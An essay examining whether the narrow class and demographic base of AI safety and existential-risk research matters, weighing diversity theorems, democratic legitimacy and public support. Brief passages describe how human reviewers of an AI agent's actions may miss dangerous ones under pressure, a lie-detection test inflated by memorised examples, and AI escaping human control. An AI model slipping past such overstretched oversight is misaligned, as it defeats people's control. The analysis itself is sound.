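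Between 2017 and 2022 Wise interviewed women who knew four organisations with especially uniform staff. The women found it discouraging when people mistook them for visitors or for operations staff, who run an organisation's offices and events. Wise noted that when operations staff are mostly women and colleagues treat them badly, the problems compound. She had wanted to ask about race too, but thinks the four organisations employed only about three people of colour between them. In most cases she wasn't sure the interviews had led to useful changes.

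During this period, the movement's most recent newcomers were noticeably more mixed by gender and race than earlier ones, but no comparable trend exists for class. Wise finds it hard to say what caused any change. The movement was also growing in countries such as the Philippines, and rising public interest in AI brought in people who might have come anyway.

A commenter from Africa who was moving into AI safety policy told Wise that fellowships and mentorship programmes had repeatedly rejected her. She wondered whether her location was a reason, and asked for remote placements and beginner roles that require few credentials. Such placements and roles would also help a carer in Manchester or a disabled graduate who can't easily move.

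### Who benefits from these programmes

A common complaint is that programmes for women or ethnic minorities mainly help people from affluent families. Crenshaw gives a reason to expect this. She imagines disadvantaged people standing on each other's shoulders in a basement, with those who have several disadvantages at the bottom and those who have only one at the top, touching the ceiling. When the people upstairs open a hatch, those at the top climb out first. A rich white woman, for example, is well placed to use a programme for women because her gender is her only disadvantage.

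A commenter on Wise's history gave an example from *The Privileged Poor*, a book about disadvantaged students at elite American colleges. A Harvard student from Mexico was delighted to find another Mexican on his floor. The neighbour turned out to be an aristocrat whose father paid for him to fly to every Dallas Cowboys home game. A scholarship for Mexican students could go to either of them, though one example can't show how often such scholarships go to the richer student.

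No diversity programme in this field appears to have published figures on its participants' class origins. Most participants probably do come from graduate families, but the same is probably true of open programmes. In the 2020 EA Survey, 17.2% of respondents were the first generation of their family to attend university. A programme that recruited from this population without regard to class would fill about 83% of its places with people from graduate families, whether it was for women or open to everyone.

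The fair test is whether programmes defined by gender or race reach fewer people from poorer families than open programmes. They could reach fewer if news of them spreads mainly through well-connected friends. A programme for an ethnic minority might reach more if families in that minority are poorer on average. Comparing the education of participants' parents at Athena and MATS would give a first answer.

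A programme for women can remove a real barrier even if its participants come from well-off families. In the law firm experiment, higher-class women received three invitations and higher-class men 13, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. These women faced doubts about their commitment despite upper-class hobbies such as sailing and polo. The women who told TIME about sexual misconduct likewise described a problem that family money can't prevent, though having money makes it easier to leave.

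But a programme for women would have offered nothing to the lower-class men in that experiment, who received a single invitation. A white man who was the first in his family to go to college commented on Wise's history that effective altruism was the only place he had ever been where people counted him as diverse. He could attend the conference meetups on socioeconomic background, but most of the mentoring was for other groups.

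Class-based support would reach him, but it would do nothing about the doubts that higher-class women face. Organisations that want to address both problems need both kinds of programme, or one with several ways to qualify. Magnify Mentoring tried the second approach in 2023 with a pilot for under-represented groups in general, including people from low-income households, people of colour and people from poorer countries. In March 2025 Magnify was waiting for an assessment of the results and had not decided whether to continue the pilot.

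## Does a narrow social base make the work worse?

Helping people from poorer families to join existential risk work may be fair to them whether or not it changes the research. Many critics go further and claim that the work suffers because the people who do it have such similar backgrounds. They often combine three arguments, each with its own premises:

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
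| Knowledge | People from similar backgrounds tackle problems in similar ways, and a group that does so misses risks and solutions that a mixed group would find |
| Legitimacy | The field influences decisions that affect everyone, these decisions depend on values as well as facts, and everyone is entitled to a say in them |
| Reach | Reducing the risk takes political power, political power takes broad support, and a movement of elite graduates can't win that support |

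Any of these could be right while the others are wrong. For example, a small group of experts could understand the risks perfectly and still have no right to choose everyone's future.

### Whether mixed groups find better answers

About ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, made the knowledge argument in *Doing EA Better*, a January 2023 critique of more than 20,000 words. They describe a typical member, "Sam", as a white man in his twenties or thirties from an upper-middle-class family who went to an elite university. They think the movement tries to make individual members less biased but neglects how groups reason. They cite research on collective intelligence and call for members from different backgrounds, less deference to leaders and more use of knowledge from outside the movement.

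One of their examples is that people who try to foresee catastrophes failed to foresee the collapse of FTX, which was one of their main funders. But professional investors also lost money on FTX, and someone in the movement had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The warning was a pseudonymous entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, and it did not win a prize. The example is therefore better evidence that the movement should listen to its critics than that it should recruit a wider mix of people.

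The best-known theoretical support comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen team does better than a team of the best individuals.

An example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how this can happen. A team wants the best of four designs, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and is equally likely to start from any of them. Ann can turn the 25-point design into the 50-point one, and the 75 into the 100. Bob can only turn the 50 into the 75, and Cat can only turn the 25 into the 50. They take turns until nobody can improve the design.

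| Team | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Ann, or any number of exact copies of Ann | 75 |
| Bob alone, or Cat alone | 68.75 |
| Bob and Cat | 81.25 |
| Ann and Cat | 75 |
| Ann and Bob | 100 |

Bob and Cat are each worse than Ann, but together they beat any number of copies of her, because all the copies get stuck at the 50-point design. Pairing Cat with Ann doesn't help, because Ann can already do everything Cat can. A different approach helps a team only if it gets past a point where the other members are stuck.

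Hong and Page's theorem has four main conditions:

- No problem solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No problem solver always finds the best solution.
- For any solution except the best, someone in the pool can improve it.
- One problem solver has a higher average score than every other.

Everyone must also agree on how good each solution is, and there must be a single best one. The random team consists of N₁ people drawn from the pool at random, with repeats allowed. For the other team, a larger number, N, are drawn separately in the same way, and the N₁ with the highest individual scores are kept. With probability one, there are values of N₁ and N for which the random team does better.

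The proof depends on both numbers being large. A large random team almost certainly includes every kind of problem solver, so someone can always improve the solution until the team reaches the best one. If N is much larger than N₁, the N₁ top scorers are all copies of the single best individual, so they all get stuck in the same places.

### Thompson's criticism and later tests

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson points out that this theorem is false as stated, because it also needs the condition that no two solutions are equally good. Without that condition, a problem solver could move between two equally good solutions and never improve. The correction is easy to make, but Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial, because it compares a team of everyone, including the best person, with a team of copies of the best person.

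Thompson imagines a pool of six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws choose the random team, which has about a 99.9% chance of including all six. Then 10,000 throws produce a long list, and the best fifty on it are all copies of the top problem solver. Employers don't face this choice, because no two job applicants are identical. Hong and Page acknowledged that the exact copies came from the simplified version they published, and that in their general version the best problem solvers are only similar.

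Their simulation is harder to dismiss because it didn't use copies. They gave 2,000 points on a circle random values from 0 to 100. Each problem solver searched for high values using three fixed step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and started where the previous one had got stuck. Ten problem solvers chosen at random reached an average of 94.5, while the ten best reached 92.6. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the test in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) with teams of nine on 1,000 circles, and the random team won 97.6% of the time.

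Choosing at random sacrificed very little individual ability in this simulation, because the problem solvers were so similar. In a typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Defenders of elite hiring think the most talented people achieve orders of magnitude more than the median person. If that is true of AI safety researchers, choosing them at random would sacrifice far more ability.

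Thompson also suspected that randomness rather than diversity explained the result. She built teams whose members differed as much as possible and found that these teams did worse than a typical random team. Grim and colleagues reply that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

A more serious problem is that ability in the simulation doesn't carry over from one circle to another, because the values are random. Grim and colleagues therefore call the best performers lucky, not expert. When they made neighbouring points similar, so that success on one circle helped to predict success on another, teams of experts usually beat more diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicates the models, concludes that they give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability.

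In AI safety, the knowledge argument is probably more convincing for forecasting and policy than for laboratory work. Someone who has found the faults in ten experiments is likely to be good at finding them in the eleventh. But nobody has had much practice at predicting how a society will respond to AI systems far more capable than people, so it is harder to know who the experts are.

### Whether class changes how people think

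Hong and Page's result concerns functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and search for solutions. They distinguish it from identity diversity, which includes differences in ethnicity, training and demographic background. They think one may well influence the other, but their theorem doesn't show this. They also warn that identity-diverse groups often have more conflict and less trust.

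An organisation that wants new methods would do better to recruit from other disciplines and occupations than to ask about applicants' parents. A cleaner's daughter and a surgeon's son may have learned the same methods from the same doctoral supervisor. An anthropologist and a machine learning engineer could approach a problem much more differently, even if both are surgeons' children.

Still, class does seem to affect what people choose to study. In *Climbing the Ivory Tower*, Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues (2024) used census records to trace 46,139 American academics from 1900 to 1969 back to their childhood homes. Many had chosen subjects close to their fathers' work. Lawyers' children, for instance, were especially likely to become law professors.

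Scientists whose fathers were at the 25th percentile of income published 17% more papers containing a new scientific word than those whose fathers were at the 75th. They were also more likely both to publish nothing and to be among the most prolific 1%. This suggests that scientists from poorer families took more risks.

But the 17% amounts to only one extra paper for every 20 scientists, and a new word is a rough sign of a new idea. Very few people from poor families became professors at the time, so those who did may have been unusually independent-minded. The publication data covered medicine, mathematics and four natural sciences, but not computer science.

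Recruiting such people doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice their ideas. Scientists with fathers at the 75th percentile were about 50% more likely to receive a Nobel Prize nomination than those with fathers at the 25th. Abramitzky and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for publications and citations.

There is similar evidence from business. *Social push and the direction of innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025) found that innovators in the United States and Finland tend to create products for people like themselves, including in socioeconomic status. An earlier version (2022) reports that entrepreneurs who had contact with peers from a lower-income group became more likely to make necessities. Their class origin hadn't changed, so researchers from rich families may also be able to learn from such contact.

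Class experience could change a judgement about AI risk, as in this invented example. A company wants an AI system to make payments and change software, with a person approving each action. Its researchers expect the reviewers to stop 90% of dangerous actions, as they did in a test. A colleague who used to work in a call centre asks how many actions the reviewers must check each hour and what happens if they fall behind. She remembers people there clicking through warnings because their manager noticed every delay but few of the mistakes. If reviewers under that pressure stop only 50% of dangerous actions, five times as many will get through as the researchers expected.

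A specialist in industrial accidents might ask the same question, and someone from a working-class family who had never done such a job might not. Here it helps to have experience of the work, which is related to class origin but not the same.

Other judgements would be the same whoever made them. Suppose a team's program for detecting when an AI system is lying catches 95% of lies in a test. Someone then notices that a third of the test examples were also in the training data, so the program may have memorised them. The 95% figure is unreliable whatever that person's parents did for a living, and the team needs to test the program on new examples.

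### Who gets to choose the risks

Cremer and Kemp (2021) make the legitimacy argument in detail in *Democratising Risk*. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, the ideas on which Bostrom and others founded the field. This approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, including that of people who don't yet exist. They think very few people alive today hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured even consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism.

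A researcher's values affect what they count as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe under his definition, as would extinction through nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

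Values also affect which remedies people favour. Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with cameras and microphones so that nobody could use a future technology to destroy civilisation. Some people would accept that to be safe, while others would regard it as a disaster in itself. Cremer and Kemp also object that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* recommends research on safe advanced AI instead of stopping or delaying its development. Someone who doesn't much want a high-technology future might prefer to stop development.

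Cremer and Kemp point out that a report by the UN Secretary-General had taken up the idea of existential risk, and that a think tank was passing researchers' advice to the British government. These examples count against the possible defence that scholars only explore ideas and governments make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp include class and income among the ways the field is unrepresentative. They want it to recruit people with different values, and they want citizens to judge its recommendations through surveys and deliberative assemblies. They also want researchers to separate estimates of risk from opinions about which futures are good.

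Cremer and Kemp also claim that democracy would make the field's judgements more accurate, based partly on Hong and Page's work. That goes too far, since Hong and Page studied how teams search for the best solution under narrow conditions. Cremer and Kemp also rely on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses Hong and Page's theorem to defend democracy, but Romaniega argues that real politics does not meet the theorem's conditions. The legitimacy argument still holds, because people can be entitled to a say even where experts would choose better.

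In May 2023, researchers at a joint workshop of the Oxford and Cambridge centres drew up a statement supporting pluralism in the field. The signatories disagreed about how to define existential risk, how to study it and what is morally important. They thought this disagreement was useful, because pursuing several approaches is safer than relying on one when there is little evidence. They called for more diversity, including socioeconomic diversity, and for more people to have a say in which approaches get support. They accepted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities.

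### Three replies

One reply is that researchers can take seriously the values of people unlike themselves. Philosophers have developed methods for handling moral uncertainty, in which a researcher weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be right. Cremer and Kemp welcome this work but object that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh the other theories once the calculation includes huge future populations.

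Suppose a researcher has 10% confidence in total utilitarianism and 90% in a view that counts only people alive now. A policy that slightly harms people today but protects a vast future scores +1,000,000 on the first view and −100 on the second. Its expected score is 0.1 × 1,000,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 99,910. A researcher who goes by expected score would therefore choose the policy, despite thinking that total utilitarianism is probably wrong.

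*Doing EA Better* adds that imagining other people's views can't replace real disagreement, because nobody is rational enough. These are good objections, but a representative research staff would not solve the problem. The Cambridge institute that houses CSER lists 27 academic staff. Even if it chose them by lottery from the whole world, using their opinions to estimate how many people hold a particular view would give a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points. A random survey of 1,000 people would reduce that to about 3 points, and an assembly would let people hear the evidence before giving their views. Also, nobody has elected the cleaners' daughter to speak for cleaners, and after fifteen years in AI research she may disagree with most of them.

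Another reply is that extinction would harm everyone, so it doesn't matter who works to prevent it. People don't expect the engineers who inspect a dam to resemble the people who live below it. Cremer and Kemp concede that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction. But people who agree on that can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking and who should bear the burden of reducing it. One policy might slow automation, which would protect lorry drivers' jobs but delay new medicines. Another might reduce the risk just as much by monitoring everyone's use of powerful computers. The choice between them depends on what people value, and someone with an incurable illness may choose differently from a lorry driver.

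Some critics also suspect that calls for diversity serve a political agenda. One critic of the 2023 statement wrote that if differences were really a strength, the field should want more homophobes, Trump supporters and people who want China to invade Taiwan. The critic thought the signatories really wanted the kinds of diversity that the left favours. The statement's coordinator denied wanting to merge the field into another movement. He agreed that a pluralist community has to exclude some people and that deciding where to stop is hard, but he thought this was no reason to give up on a wider range of methods and ethical views.

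The critic was right that "more diversity" is too vague. If organisers choose which differences to include, they can easily favour people who share their politics. A commenter familiar with CSER made the related point that the most activist dissenters can crowd out quieter ones. Choosing members of a citizens' assembly by lottery largely avoids this problem, because nobody selects them for their views, and some will probably hold opinions that the field's reformers dislike.

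The legitimacy argument is therefore a stronger case for public participation than for changing who does the research. Recruiting from more social classes might make researchers more willing to listen to the public, but it would not give the public any power over the researchers' recommendations.

### Whether the movement needs ordinary supporters

The reach argument is that a narrow social base makes it harder to turn recommendations into law. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, argues that a few well-connected experts can't defeat the AI industry through private meetings. By then, a political fundraising network backed by investors and AI executives had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, said that the people AI affects most will fight hardest. Transformer's examples include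 content moderators in Nairobi and first-generation graduates struggling to find work, both barely present in AI safety.

The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He thinks AI safety's main assets are its experts' credibility and vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He also fears that a coalition addressing everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk. A rule on AI in hospitals, for example, might satisfy nurses without making an AI system less likely to escape human control.

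Public opinion already favours AI safety. In an autumn 2026 AP-NORC Center poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In another survey, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

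This support has limits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about its benefits for science. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. That is compatible with eight in ten wanting human control, because people can consider many things important and still rank extinction last. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks.

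These polls suggest that most people can agree with some of AI safety's aims without the field changing who it employs. They don't show that the field's elite graduates persuaded anyone, since many people may hold these views because they are worried about jobs.

Turning agreement into organised support is harder. In March 2026 a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at another protest in September.

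The coalition behind a walkout planned for 20 October was much broader. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race as a partner alongside National Nurses United, Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and others. The page also quotes someone who believes that AI could kill all humans, so a group can join a broad coalition and still talk about extinction. The list doesn't show how many nurses took part, but a union can contact thousands of members whom an AI safety group would struggle to reach.

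Most of these partners lean left. One reader told Transformer that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing government, and that conservatives also have reasons to fear mass unemployment and extinction. Ortutay and Sanders found concern about the speed of AI in both main parties. So organisers could try churches, veterans' groups and small business associations as well as progressive campaigns.

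New messengers can also say things that others in the field regret. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement. Sherman was a former television producer who had known nothing about AI until a few years earlier. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. He may still be right that people listen more readily to someone from their own community than to a stranger who uses unfamiliar jargon.

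### When the arguments conflict

The knowledge argument supports hiring researchers with different training and work experience, while the reach argument supports alliances with unions and other large organisations. Neither measure would necessarily give the public a say. A citizens' assembly might even reach a decision that both the researchers and their allies dislike. For example, after hearing the evidence, it might accept a somewhat higher risk from AI in return for faster medical research. A union might object because its members would lose work, and many safety researchers would think the assembly had made a terrible mistake.

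Anyone who accepts the legitimacy argument has to give that decision a lot of weight, even if they would have chosen differently. The argument is still the strongest of the three, because there is good evidence for its main factual premise, that the field influences choices about values that affect everyone. It also doesn't depend on whether a simulation resembles a research team or whether a coalition will hold together.

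The harder problem is deciding who belongs in the assembly. If an AI system could kill people everywhere, an assembly of Americans can't accept the risk on behalf of people in Kenya or India. It could advise the American government on what to allow, but people outside the country would still have no say.
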